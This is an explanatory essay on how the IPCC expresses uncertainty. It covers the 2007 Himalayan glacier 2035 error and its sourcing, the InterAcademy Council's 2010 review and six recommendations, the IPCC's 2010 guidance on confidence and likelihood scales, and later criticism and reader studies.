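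A better reason was that many of the quantities had no settled definition. The cost of cutting emissions depends on what counts as a cost, the future it is compared with (the reference case) and the discount rate. Swart and colleagues put the rate for society at about 5% and the rate for private investors at 15% or more. At 5%, a fuel saving of $100 in 25 years' time is worth about $30 today, and at 15% it is worth about $3. There is little point in giving a probability for "the cost" before choosing a rate, but this is an argument for defining the cost first. Working Group III did draw up rules requiring authors to report the discount rate, year, region and reference case, though it did not manage to make all the reference cases consistent. Once authors have fixed these, they can estimate how likely the cost is to fall within a given range.

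Manning and colleagues reported that Working Group III also had very few publications to support estimates of uncertainty for policy costs, mitigation potentials or future emissions. But the guidance allowed the group to base likelihoods on the views of experts. Swart and colleagues conceded that experts could in theory estimate the most likely cost of implementing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, but thought it more useful to ask how the cost would depend on the design of policies. That question is more useful to a government choosing between policies, but the cost of each policy would still be uncertain, and a probability could express that uncertainty.

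The rules in Working Group III's own 2007 IPCC report also allowed numbers where experts largely agreed and the evidence was plentiful. The report's example was several controlled experiments in the field that all point to the same result, a standard few findings about energy policy could meet. Under the less demanding 2005 guidance, the finding on emissions should also have received a confidence or likelihood rating. The group's preferred scale still relied partly on subjective probability. Its Technical Summary defined the level of agreement as expressing "the subjective probability of the results being in a certain realm", while its Summary for Policymakers defined it as the authors' judgement of how far the literature concurred. The two definitions are not equivalent, since many studies can agree with one another when they all share the same mistaken assumption.

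The report authors' judgement is also harder to check later without numbers. Rachel Jonassen and Roger Pielke Jr. catalogued 2,744 findings from the 2007 reports, including 360 with likelihood ratings in the full text of Working Group I's volume. Pielke explained in *How Many Findings of the IPCC AR4 WG I are Incorrect?* (2011) that if those ratings are accurate, about 100 of the 360, or 28%, should eventually prove wrong. A failure rate close to that would be a sign of good judgement, despite the paper's title, and a much lower one would mean that the report authors could have used stronger words. Nobody can make the same comparison for findings rated "high agreement, much evidence", because the phrase does not imply a particular failure rate.

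## The glacier error and the review of 2010

The best-known mistake in the 2007 reports was to use the language of probability for a claim that the authors had not checked. It differs from the errors that should appear in those reports even if the authors judged the evidence perfectly.

The mistake was in Working Group II's chapter on Asia, where the IPCC stated that glaciers were receding faster in the Himalaya than anywhere else. It said that if warming continued at the current rate, the "likelihood of them disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was "very high", and that their total area would "likely shrink" from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. It cited a 2005 report by the conservation organisation WWF as its source.

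A careful reader could have found several problems without opening another document. The chapter described the glaciers as disappearing by 2035 but also gave a remaining area of 100,000 square kilometres, an 80% loss. It used stronger wording for total loss than for the 80% loss, although total loss cannot be more probable, because the glaciers would have to lose 80% of their area first. The table cited to show that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than others listed only Himalayan glaciers. It also gave the Pindari Glacier's retreat as 135.2 metres a year, but the same row showed a retreat of 2,840 metres in 121 years, which is 23.5 metres a year. The higher figure came from dividing by 21 instead of 121.

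A glaciologist would have noticed further problems with the figures. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010) puts the actual area of the Himalayan glaciers at about 33,000 square kilometres, a third of the area that was supposed to remain in 2035. It also calculates that the glaciers would have had to shrink after 1999 at 25 times the estimated rate for 1960 to 1999 to vanish by 2035.

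### Where the date came from

The area figures come from a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who expected the total area of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999 the Indian environmental magazine *Down to Earth* printed the prediction in an article on the Himalaya and gave the year as 2035.

The same article claimed that the glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035, and attributed this to a study for the International Commission for Snow and Ice. Syed Iqbal Hasnain, an Indian glaciologist, wrote the study, which was never published. According to Cogley and colleagues, it gives no date for the glaciers' disappearance and makes no comparison with other regions. In 1999, *New Scientist* also printed the 2035 date and attributed it to Hasnain, who later told the news agency IPS that it was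 a "journalistic assumption". WWF took the claim from *New Scientist*, and the IPCC cited WWF.

The IPCC's text probably came from the magazine *Down to Earth*, not from the WWF report it cited. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, compared the documents and found that the chapter's wording closely matched the magazine's. The figure of 500,000 square kilometres does not appear in the WWF report. The magazine's table listed the same glaciers in the same order as the IPCC's, with the same division error, while WWF had the correct rate for Pindari. Banerjee and Collins suggest that an author pasted the magazine's text into a draft, perhaps as working notes, and that a colleague added the WWF citation later when a reviewer asked for more references. They call this speculation, but the shared division error is strong evidence that the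 table came from the magazine, because two people are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

### Comments that did not change the text

The IPCC keeps its review comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders could later see what had happened in review. According to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), six experts reviewed the section in the first draft and none criticised it. Reviewers questioned the second draft more closely. The table combines the council's account of their comments with Banerjee and Collins's.

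| Comment on the second draft | Authors' reply | Result in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| David Saltz asked how 100,000 km² could remain if the glaciers had disappeared | "Missed to clarify this one" | The contradiction stayed |
| Hayley Fowler pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were expanding | They could not get the papers and would consider them for the final version | No change |
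| A reviewer asked for data on glaciers outside the Himalaya | "Revised the section" | No such data |
| Clair Hanson, of the IPCC's support staff, noted that the section had only one reference | "More references added" | Two more references, one of them to WWF |
| The government of Japan questioned the probability of the glaciers melting | "Appropriate revisions and edits made" | The word "likely" before "shrink" |

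The Indian government called the conclusion in the draft Summary for Policymakers "very drastic" and asked that it be deleted or supported with a reference. The published summary shortened that part and omitted the 2035 date, but the date stayed in the chapter and in Working Group II's Technical Summary.

Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and an author in another part of the assessment, may also have warned Dr Lal, an author of the Asia chapter, outside the formal review. Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010) quotes a newspaper report in which Kaser recalled writing to Lal some months before publication. Lal denied receiving the letter.

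The Asia chapter's authors had 1,553 comments to deal with over two drafts, which helps to explain why they missed some, but not why they answered Japan as they did. When the Japanese government asked about a probability, the authors added the calibrated word "likely" to the sentence. In Working Group II's report, that word meant a probability of 66 to 90%. No measurement, model or panel of experts supported that range, as the authors could have discovered by looking for the sentence's source.

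The phrase "likelihood … is very high" combined parts of two official IPCC terms, "very likely" and "very high confidence", but was not itself on any IPCC scale. Banerjee and Collins criticised *The New York Times* for misquoting it as "very likely" and *The Sunday Times* for telling readers that it meant a probability above 90%. The mistakes were understandable because both official terms meant a chance of about nine in ten or better, and few readers would suspect that a similar phrase in the same report had no defined meaning.

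The error was mainly in sourcing. IPCC rules allowed authors to use work that had not been peer reviewed, but required them to assess the quality of each such source first. If the authors had written "according to WWF, the glaciers may disappear by 2035", they would still have repeated a false claim. But readers would have known its source, and would not have thought that IPCC authors had weighed the evidence and found the outcome highly probable.

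### The IPCC's admission

On 19 January 2010 the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told reporters in Abu Dhabi, "let's say we slipped up on one number", but added that this took nothing away from the evidence for climate change (AFP, 2010). The next day the IPCC's leaders acknowledged in a statement that the glacier paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the organisation's standards of evidence had not been properly applied, and they expressed regret (IPCC, 2010).

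The InterAcademy Council later criticised the IPCC's response to the glacier error. In its statement, issued more than a month after the error had become widely known, the IPCC neither said plainly that the claim was wrong nor promised a correction. The IPCC's leaders blamed the delay partly on a vacancy in the main communications job. They also said that the secretariat had lost its working relationship with the author groups and their support staff, which had disbanded after finishing their reports. Nobody was clearly responsible for dealing with mistakes found in a published IPCC report.

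In its list of errata, the IPCC (2018) replaced the passage with "Many Himalayan glaciers are retreating" and changed the Pindari figure to 23.5. The new sentence has no date or probability. The Fifth Assessment later provided a better estimate, projecting that the glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 if the world warmed by 1.8°C and by 68% if it warmed by 3.7°C, according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"*.

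### How the InterAcademy Council worked

The glacier error became public soon after someone released emails between climate scientists without permission, many of them from the University of East Anglia. Critics said the emails showed attempts to misrepresent data. Polls in the United States and Britain found falling public confidence in climate science, but the two controversies were so close together that the polls could not show how much of the fall was due to the glacier error.

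In February 2010 the IPCC told governments that there should be an independent review of its procedures, and environment ministers discussed the idea at a meeting in Bali, according to the IPCC's cover note to the InterAcademy Council's *Review of the IPCC Processes and Procedures* (2010). Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, formally requested the review on 10 March. The UN Environment Programme, one of the two bodies that had set up the IPCC, signed a $950,000 contract for the work, and several governments contributed money.

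The IPCC had therefore asked for its own review, and one of its parent bodies was paying for much of it. The council tried to protect the review's independence by choosing the committee itself, after inviting science and engineering academies to nominate candidates. It appointed twelve people, with Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, as chair and Roseanne Diab of the Academy of Science of South Africa as vice-chair. The members included the chemist Mario Molina, the economist Maureen Cropper and the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe, who had helped write the 1990 IPCC chapter that graded its findings with stars.

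The committee had about four months. It met in Amsterdam, in Montreal and near London, and broadcast parts of the first two meetings online. Smaller groups of members met in Brazil, China and the United States. The committee also interviewed experts, circulated a questionnaire and posted it on its website for anyone to answer. More than 400 people contributed. Both supporters and critics of the IPCC took part, and the American meeting included Stephen Schneider, co-author of the IPCC's first uncertainty guidance, and Roger Pielke Jr., who would soon publish a count of the 2007 findings. Twelve outside experts reviewed the committee's draft, and two monitors checked that the committee had considered their comments.

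Shapiro's committee examined procedures and did not try to judge whether the IPCC had climate science right. It released its report on 30 August 2010, in time for governments to consider it at their October meeting. Overall, it concluded that the assessment process had been successful but that the IPCC needed to reform its management.

For the glacier error, the committee blamed the authors, who had not considered the reviewers' comments carefully, and the Review Editors, who were responsible for making sure they did. It also found that the authors had not properly evaluated a source that lacked peer review. IPCC rules required authors to mark such sources in their reference lists, but the committee found few marked in any of the three 2007 reports. The committee considered the rules adequate but recommended making them more specific and enforcing them.

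### High confidence in vague statements

On uncertainty, the committee most sharply criticized the confidence ratings in Working Group II's Summary for Policymakers. Under the 2005 guidance, such ratings were reserved mainly for findings with "high agreement, much evidence", though authors could also use a numerical scale whenever they thought it appropriate.

One finding rated "high confidence" was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall "by up to 50% by 2020". Another was that the cost of adapting to sea-level rise "could amount to at least 5-10% of GDP". Each rested on a small number of unpublished studies. The committee pointed out that rating the findings by evidence and agreement would have made this weakness clear.

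The finding on yields had a second problem, which the committee raised in a footnote. Because of the words "up to 50%", the statement would arguably be true whatever happened, even if yields fell by only 2%. Taken literally, it therefore gave readers almost no information, and there was little evidence to support reading it as a warning that yields might halve.

Other findings lacked the details needed to test them. For Central and Eastern Europe, the group predicted less summer rain, greater health risks from heatwaves, slower forest growth and more frequent peat fires, all with "high confidence". It gave no date or amount of warming, and readers could not tell whether the rating applied to each prediction or to all of them together.

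The group also expected, with "very high confidence", that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts of climate change". The committee accepted that this might be true but thought nobody should assign it a probability. It found many of the summary's 71 conclusions about future impacts similarly imprecise.

A scale that measures only the chance of being correct encourages vague claims. "Wheat yields in this province will fall by at least 10% by 2050" might have a probability of 40%. If the author removes the date, amount and province, the probability rises towards 100%, although the author has learned nothing new. Moss and Schneider anticipated this in 2000, when they told authors to make claims specific enough to be informative. The 2005 guidance called for a "well-defined outcome" on the likelihood scale but not on the confidence scale, which Working Group II mostly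 used.

The committee criticised Working Group I less, because that group also published intervals and probability distributions, but it still doubted that the group needed two scales. It asked why anyone should add "very high confidence" to the statement that rolling two sixes is extremely unlikely, which was the IPCC's own example. A confidence rating is redundant there because everyone understands fair dice, but for the untested coin described earlier it would add information that the probability does not give. The committee had a stronger objection to the group's overlapping categories, under which an event with a 55% probability was both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not".

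The committee largely accepted Working Group III's decision to avoid numerical scales. Of the 26 main conclusions in that group's summary, 22 were qualitative. One quantitative conclusion was that the cost of cutting emissions in 2030 would be between 3% of world GDP and a small gain. That range came from the best estimates of different economic models, each with its own assumptions, so the committee thought it would be wrong to attach a likelihood to it without first judging which models were better.

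### The six recommendations

The committee made six recommendations on evidence and uncertainty:

1. Every Working Group should rate the evidence and agreement behind its findings in its Summary for Policymakers and Technical Summary, and may add a probability where appropriate. The committee thought that readers learn most about scientific uncertainty from the nature, number and quality of the studies and from how far they agree.

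2. Chapter authors should give a traceable account of how they arrived at their ratings. In the 2007 reports the committee could not tell whose judgements the ratings expressed or how the authors had reached a consensus.

3. Authors should give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and only with sufficient evidence. They should also state whether a probability comes from measurements, expert judgement or model runs. The committee saw little sense in assigning a probability when researchers lack confidence in the underlying evidence.

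4. Authors should not use the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. Vague claims are hard to refute, so a high rating for one means little. Readers may also mistake "confidence" for the statistical kind, which researchers calculate from data.

5. The IPCC should state likelihoods in numbers as well as words. The committee cited studies in which people interpreted words such as "likely" very differently, even with the IPCC's definitions in front of them.

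6. Where practical, authors should use formal methods of expert elicitation, which are structured procedures for obtaining probabilities from specialists, for key results. Studies suggested that informal discussion, especially when it aims at consensus, gives too little weight to extreme outcomes and so may understate the uncertainty.

Understanding Uncertainty agreed with the committee's comments but was not convinced by its preferred scale for evidence and agreement. A large but badly conducted study can produce a precise but unreliable estimate. The programme suggested borrowing from GRADE, a scale used in medicine that rates evidence from "high" to "very low" quality by how likely further research is to change the estimate. GRADE has the advantage that readers know what to expect. A "low quality" rating means that further research is very likely to have an important impact on confidence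 in the estimate and is likely to change the estimate.

Of the six recommendations, the traceable account would have done most to prevent the glacier error. An author who had to write down the basis for the 2035 date would have found a magazine article or an advocacy group's report, and a reviewer could have followed the reference. A rating of "limited evidence" would also have warned readers, but only if the authors had looked at the evidence before choosing it. The remaining recommendations deal with how authors express a judgement, and the Asia chapter's authors had not made one. To address that problem, the committee relied on proposals outside these six, including one to have Review Editors summarise the most important comments, which authors would then have to answer in detail.

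### The Dutch audit and the defence of the main findings

Before the committee reported, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) had separately examined Working Group II's report and Summary for Policymakers. PBL questioned the findings on African farming and the cost of adapting to sea-level rise, and Shapiro's committee cited it when discussing both. PBL also observed that the summary concentrated more on the harmful effects of climate change than the chapters did, an approach participating governments had agreed to. Such a selection can give a gloomier picture than the full report even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

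PBL nevertheless concluded that the assessment's key findings were unaffected, and many scientists made the same point. The 2035 claim was not part of the evidence that the world was warming or that greenhouse gases were the main cause. In its January statement, the IPCC defended the Synthesis Report's conclusion that glacier loss would accelerate during the century and reduce water supplies. That report had not used the 2035 date. *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, argued that people should judge an organisation by how it deals with errors rather than by whether it makes any.

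The Pembina Institute's *External review affirms quality of UN-backed climate research, suggests changes* (2010) extended this defence to the findings that had little evidence behind them. The institute, a Canadian environmental think tank, pointed out that the committee had not called those findings untrue. They concerned particular regions, where the science was less developed than for the world as a whole.

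The defence is right about the causes of warming, but an official planning water supplies in northern India needed the regional chapter. That official could not have learned from the global findings, however sound, whether to prepare for rivers without glaciers in 25 years. Pembina was also right that a claim with little evidence may turn out to be true. But "high confidence" meant a chance of about 8 in 10, and a few unpublished studies were a poor basis for that figure. If some authors had used the term without good evidence, readers could no longer rely on it elsewhere in the same summary without checking the sources themselves, which calibrated language is supposed to make unnecessary.

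In *Himalayan Glaciers*, glaciologists Kargel, Cogley and colleagues (2011) wrote that the error had helped to trigger a worldwide political retreat from climate negotiations and might prove one of the more consequential scientific missteps in history. The first claim is doubtful because the Copenhagen climate summit had already ended in disappointment in December 2009, a month before the IPCC admitted the error.

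### The decisions at Busan

Government delegates to the IPCC met in Busan, South Korea, from 11 to 14 October 2010. The IPCC's *Decisions taken by the Panel at its 32nd Session* (2010) records that they agreed with all six recommendations on evidence and uncertainty.

They also endorsed new guidance on the use of literature that had not been peer-reviewed and took note of new guidance on the role of Review Editors. They agreed that the IPCC needed a procedure for correcting errors in published reports, and considered a draft whose steps depended on the kind of text containing the suspected error. A task group of 20 countries was to work out further details, with proposals due by the end of January 2011.

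The delegates were more cautious about other parts of the review. They accepted only "in principle" the plan to concentrate authors' replies on the most important comments. The committee had also wanted governments to submit written comments on each Summary for Policymakers before its approval session, to make these sessions shorter and less open to political pressure. The delegates replied that they already used both written comments and objections from the floor, and decided no change was necessary.

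The delegates at Busan already had a draft of new uncertainty guidance for the Fifth Assessment. They asked the Working Groups' co-chairs to bring a final version to the next session, with more detail on traceable accounts and an explanation of how it addressed each of the six recommendations.

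## The 2010 guidance note and how it answered the review

The IPCC finished its new guidance in November 2010, a month after delegates at Busan had seen a draft, and governments accepted it the following May. Thirteen people wrote it, including a co-chair from each Working Group. Under the 2005 rules, authors could often choose between uncertainty scales. Mastrandrea and colleagues instead asked them to judge the evidence and agreement behind a finding first, then derive a level of confidence, and only then decide whether they could state a probability.

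### Rating the evidence and the agreement

Evidence includes theory, data, model results, expert judgement and an understanding of the mechanisms involved. Authors rate it "limited", "medium" or "robust". In 2005 they rated only the amount of evidence, but under the 2010 note they also consider its type, quality and consistency, so a large number of poor studies should no longer count as strong evidence.

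Agreement is rated "low", "medium" or "high", and it refers to the whole scientific community, not only the team writing the chapter. It is different from consistency. For example, five small studies of a coral reef may all report the same decline, but specialists may still disagree because all five used the same doubtful method.

The table shows the nine combinations and what authors may report for each.

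| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or a probability, if possible | Confidence or a probability, if possible | Confidence or a probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Evidence and agreement terms only | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability, if possible |

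When authors cannot assign a confidence level or a probability, they report the evidence and agreement terms themselves, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement". Members of the writing team later advised authors to state a confidence level whenever they could in the three cases without a specific rule.

Confidence increases towards the top right of the table, but Mastrandrea and colleagues did not assign a fixed confidence level to each combination of evidence and agreement. Two teams that both find "medium evidence, high agreement" can therefore follow the rules and still report different levels of confidence.

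The 2010 guidance note kept the five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", but removed the numbers attached to them. "High confidence" now meant only that the authors considered the finding well supported, and readers were not to convert it into a probability.

### Adding a probability

Authors who can quantify the uncertainty may use the likelihood scale. When appropriate, they may also use the three additional terms marked with an asterisk, which come from the 2007 reports.

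| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges still overlap, but authors must choose the most informative wording, so someone who is 93% sure should write "very likely". A range such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution, is better still.

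The 2010 guidance note kept the six levels of precision but no longer let authors choose freely between scales at three of them. When authors know only the direction of a change, or its size to within a factor of ten, they give a confidence level if possible and otherwise use the evidence and agreement terms. When they can give a range, they give its likelihood if possible and otherwise a confidence level.

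The guidance note's rules for combining the confidence and likelihood scales are not quite consistent. Authors should give the probability of an event only when they have high or very high confidence. Yet the note lets them leave confidence unstated at those levels, which implies that they will sometimes give a probability with lower confidence. The note states no minimum confidence for giving a range.

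Mastrandrea and colleagues also allowed authors to state findings with overwhelming support as facts, so the rules provided for words like "unequivocal" for the first time. They encouraged authors to rate causes and effects separately. A team might have high confidence that five degrees of warming would ruin a region's maize harvest, but consider that much warming unlikely. A single combined rating would hide the severity of the harm, which a planner may need to know even if the harm is improbable.

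### One finding, step by step

The Fifth Assessment contained a finding that shows the procedure well. The IPCC rated it very likely, with high confidence, that 1983 to 2012 was the Northern Hemisphere's warmest 30-year period in 800 years. It rated the same claim for 1,400 years as likely, with medium confidence. Both ratings appear in ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019). A team following the 2010 rules could have reached them like this:

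1. **Define the finding.** "Recent decades were unusually warm" is too vague to test. The team specifies the hemisphere, the length of the period and the number of centuries it will compare.
2. **Record individual views.** Each author writes down an estimate before the discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Authors may also stay too close to the previous assessment's figure.
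3. **Rate the evidence.** Thermometer records cover only the most recent part of the period. For earlier centuries the team relies on natural records such as tree rings, ice cores and lake sediments. It might call the evidence "robust" for 800 years but only "medium" for 1,400, because fewer records go back that far.
4. **Rate the agreement.** If research groups using different records and methods nearly all find no warmer period in the past 800 years, agreement is "high". If their results differ more for the earlier centuries, it is "medium".
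5. **Derive the confidence.** The team settles on high confidence for 800 years and medium confidence for 1,400.
6. **Decide whether a probability is possible.** The natural records do not give one exact temperature history, but statisticians can generate many histories that fit them. Suppose that 93% of these contain no warmer 30-year period in the past 800 years, and 75% contain none in the past 1,400. If the team trusts the method, the first result is "very likely" and the second "likely".
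7. **Write the traceable account.** This goes in the chapter, where specialists can check it.

In the traceable account, the team would explain which natural records it accepted and rejected, and how it combined them, since two temperature histories that use the same tree rings are not independent. It would also state its assumptions, for example that trees in the year 900 responded to warmth as modern trees do, and explain that the shortage of early records lowered the second rating. If someone later found good sediment records from the eighth century, readers would know which rating to reconsider.

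The 1,400-year rating does not meet the stricter version of the rule, because it gives a probability despite only medium confidence. But the IPCC printed the confidence level beside it. A reader learns more from "likely, medium confidence" than from no probability at all, so the looser version of the rule seems better.

### The answers to the six recommendations

The co-chairs of the Working Groups added two annexes to the guidance. In the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, Annex A explains what had changed since 2005, and Annex B responds to the InterAcademy Council's six recommendations. The co-chairs did not label any of them as declined. The last column of the table compares their response with what the Council had asked for.

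| Recommendation | What the IPCC did, and why | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rate evidence and agreement in every summary | Made both ratings the basis of every key finding, but let authors print only confidence or likelihood, so that all three groups could share one framework | Adapted |
| Give a traceable account | Required one in the chapter for every key finding | Adopted |
| Give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and state their basis | Limited probabilities to findings with high or very high confidence, as a sign of sufficient evidence | Mostly adopted |
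| Do not use the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes | Removed the numbers from the scale, so that readers would not take confidence for a probability | Adapted |
| State likelihoods in numbers as well as words | Promised to display the definitions more often and encouraged precise figures, but did not require a number beside each word | Adapted |
| Use formal expert elicitation where practical | Asked authors to consider it when appropriate, and gave no reason for the weaker wording | Declined as a requirement |

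The first answer departs furthest from the committee's reasoning. The committee wanted people who read only the summary to see how much evidence supported each finding. Suppose a claim about African harvests rests on a few studies, but specialists agree with it. Under the committee's plan, the summary would include the words "limited evidence". Under the new rules, it could give only "medium confidence", and a reader would have to open the chapter to learn how few studies supported the claim.

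Mastrandrea and Mach, who helped write the guidance, said a confidence scale was worth keeping because authors could apply a version without numbers to findings from social science and other fields that study human choices. Working Group III had refused to use the numerical scales in 2007, so this improved consistency. The new rules also dealt with the committee's complaint about dice, because an author who writes that rolling two sixes is extremely unlikely no longer needs to add "very high confidence".

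The fourth answer solves only half the problem, because removing the number from "very high confidence" does not make Working Group II's claim about future impacts in Europe any less vague. Plenty of evidence supports the claim and few experts would dispute it, so it could still receive the top rating. The only safeguard is a one-sentence warning from Mastrandrea and colleagues against findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning", and they did not require authors to give a date, place or amount.

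The IPCC also kept the overlapping categories that the committee had criticised, such as "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not".

### What the review caused

The IPCC had already started revising its uncertainty guidance when the review was published. The co-chairs held a meeting on uncertainty at Jasper Ridge, a biological preserve at Stanford, on 6 and 7 July 2010, almost eight weeks before Shapiro's committee published its report on 30 August. The cover of the guidance describes the meeting as part of a workplan that the IPCC had agreed in advance. That is the IPCC's own account, but it is consistent with earlier practice, since the Maynooth meeting had led to new guidance for the previous assessment in much the same way.

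According to the IPCC's Annex A, participants at Jasper Ridge decided to write new guidance that would distinguish the scales more clearly and help the Working Groups use them consistently. The main aim of the revision therefore came after the IPCC requested the review in March but before the committee reported. By July the committee was gathering evidence, partly in public, so participants may have guessed what it would criticise.

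It is harder to tell why the 2010 note removed the numbers from the confidence scale. The committee had objected to subjective probabilities for vague claims, so the change looks like a response to its fourth recommendation. But Mastrandrea and Mach gave a reason unrelated to the review. The confidence and likelihood scales both had numbers in 2005, and authors had sometimes used them interchangeably. Removing the numbers from confidence would keep the two scales distinct. Mastrandrea and Mach were on the writing team, so they may have preferred to describe the change as their own idea. Still, the confusion they described was real, and either reason would have been enough to make the change.

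Other parts of the 2010 note's response predated the review. Moss and Schneider had asked for traceable accounts in 2000, and the IPCC had asked again in 2005. The rule linking probability to confidence also had a precedent in 2005 and 2006, when researchers argued that it is irrational to call an outcome very likely or very unlikely if confidence in the underlying science is low.

Research on how people interpret the IPCC's vocabulary may also have prompted the changes. A co-author of that research wrote, in Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, that the IPCC had changed its guidelines partly in response to a 2009 paper by David Budescu and colleagues. As a co-author, the writer had an interest in the claim, and Mastrandrea and colleagues cited other studies of readers but not that paper. Any influence may have come through the committee,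 which used research on readers to support its fifth recommendation.

The review most clearly affected traceable accounts. The delegates at Busan had the committee's report when they asked for more detail on these accounts, and the final text instructs authors four times in three pages to provide them. The review also led the delegates to ask for a written answer to each recommendation, which became Annex B. Without the review, the IPCC would almost certainly still have issued new guidance, probably with similar scales. But it would have had less reason to insist that authors explain their ratings, and outsiders would have had no list of promises to check.

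The co-chairs who wrote Annex B had convened the Jasper Ridge meeting, and three of them had helped write the guidance, so the annex was not an independent check. They described the guidance as addressing the "key elements" of the recommendations, a phrase that leaves room for omissions.

### Objections in *Climatic Change*

In 2011 the journal *Climatic Change* published a special issue on how the IPCC handles uncertainty. Gary Yohe, one of the issue's two editors, and Kristie Ebi, who contributed a paper, had both helped write the new guidance. The contributors could no longer change the official text, but they hoped to influence the teams that would use it. Mastrandrea and Mach explained the guidance in the same issue but did not reply to the other papers individually.

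One objection concerned the order and meaning of the two scales. In *Reasoning about climate uncertainty*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) argued that the 2007 reports had mixed likelihood and confidence ambiguously, and that some likelihood ratings already included a hidden judgement of confidence. Mastrandrea and Mach answered that evidence and agreement support confidence, which in turn supports likelihood. They also wanted the two scales to describe different aspects of uncertainty.

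That tells authors which judgement to make first, but not how to handle doubts about their models. Suppose the models give an outcome a 92% probability, but the authors think there is a 20% chance that the models lack an important process, which would lower the probability to 50%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 84%. Authors who include their doubts in the probability would write "likely", while those who express their doubts as a confidence level could write "very likely" and add "medium confidence". Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to consider all plausible sources of uncertainty and to estimate the role of missing or mistaken processes, but not which of these two methods to use, so the disagreement from 2007 could continue under the new rules.

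Removing the numbers from the confidence terms also made them less informative. In 2007, an official could take "high confidence" to mean about 8 in 10 and use that figure to compare the costs of different plans, but after 2010 the term had no figure. The change also made the authors' judgement harder to check later, because Pielke's method of calculating how many findings should prove wrong works only for terms with a probability attached.

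Mastrandrea and Mach answered that authors could still use the likelihood scale when they had quantitative information, and that a confidence scale without numbers would suit more kinds of research. This is persuasive for cases like the African harvests in the 2007 report, where "about 8 in 10" rested on a few unpublished studies and gave readers little information. It is less persuasive when experts could have given a reasonable estimate but chose the easier scale. The rules encourage experts to give a probability in such cases but do not require it.

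Several contributors wanted a way to say "we don't know". James Risbey and Terence O'Kane argued that this is sometimes the best answer to a government's question, and that the IPCC had avoided it. Curry (2011) excerpts their paper, among others, in *Climatic Change special issue on uncertainty guidance for the IPCC*. Curry distinguished ignorance that more research could reduce from ignorance that it could not, and thought that leaving out both made overconfidence inevitable.

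The closest the new rules come to a category for ignorance is the option of writing "limited evidence, low agreement" without a confidence level. That works when a few studies disagree, but less well when nobody has studied a question, since there is no evidence to call limited and nobody to agree or disagree. Mastrandrea and colleagues had cited a 2005 paper by Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai as a source for their six levels of precision. According to Curry, that paper had explicitly recommended including ignorance, so they probably left it out deliberately.

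Ebi objected to the way the rules treat theory as one kind of evidence. She described how the International Agency for Research on Cancer rates theory and data separately when it decides whether a substance causes cancer. Physicists may have a well-tested theory that predicts a change nobody has measured yet, or fishermen may have decades of catch records showing a decline that nobody can explain. An IPCC team could rate the evidence as "medium" in both cases, although the first needs measurements and the second needs an explanation. The 2010 rules require authors to describe the type of evidence in the chapter, but someone reading only the summary would not see the difference.

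Curry also questioned how much agreement should count. Drawing on work by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, she argued that as more experts give their opinions, those opinions can outweigh the evidence. If ten scientists have read the same three studies, their agreement is not ten separate confirmations. Mastrandrea and colleagues had anticipated this problem within author teams, so they suggested that members write down their views before discussing them. But the agreement rating refers to the wider scientific community, whose members have been reading one another's papers for years. Curry also accused the 2007 report of neglecting natural causes of warming, but her point about double counting does not depend on that claim.

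Other contributors wanted the IPCC to publish its authors' disagreements. Robert Socolow, who used the reports to advise policymakers, asked for a synthesis that included the differences remaining after discussion, especially about the most damaging outcomes. In 2007 some authors had thought a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C very unlikely, while others thought nobody could determine its probability. Readers of the summary learned only that such values "cannot be excluded". The new guidance encouraged authors to report more about extreme outcomes and to identify topics on which they should describe a range of views. It did not require them to publish the estimates they had written down before their discussions.

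Yohe and his co-editor, Michael Oppenheimer, suggested that authors might even give up their anonymity within these discussions. In the passages Curry reproduced, they found it "troubling" that the IPCC had repeatedly declined to explore formal elicitation. They pointed out that researchers had studied that method extensively but had published little on whether the IPCC's own informal discussions worked. The new guidance mentioned formal elicitation as an option, much as Moss and Schneider had ten years earlier.

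## What readers take the words to mean

Fixed definitions help only if readers use them. After the 2007 reports, psychologists began giving people sentences from IPCC assessments and asking what probabilities the words conveyed. Most readers gave figures closer to 50% than the official scale allows, even when they could look the scale up.

### The Illinois experiment

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them altered, on subjects such as heatwaves and sea level. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

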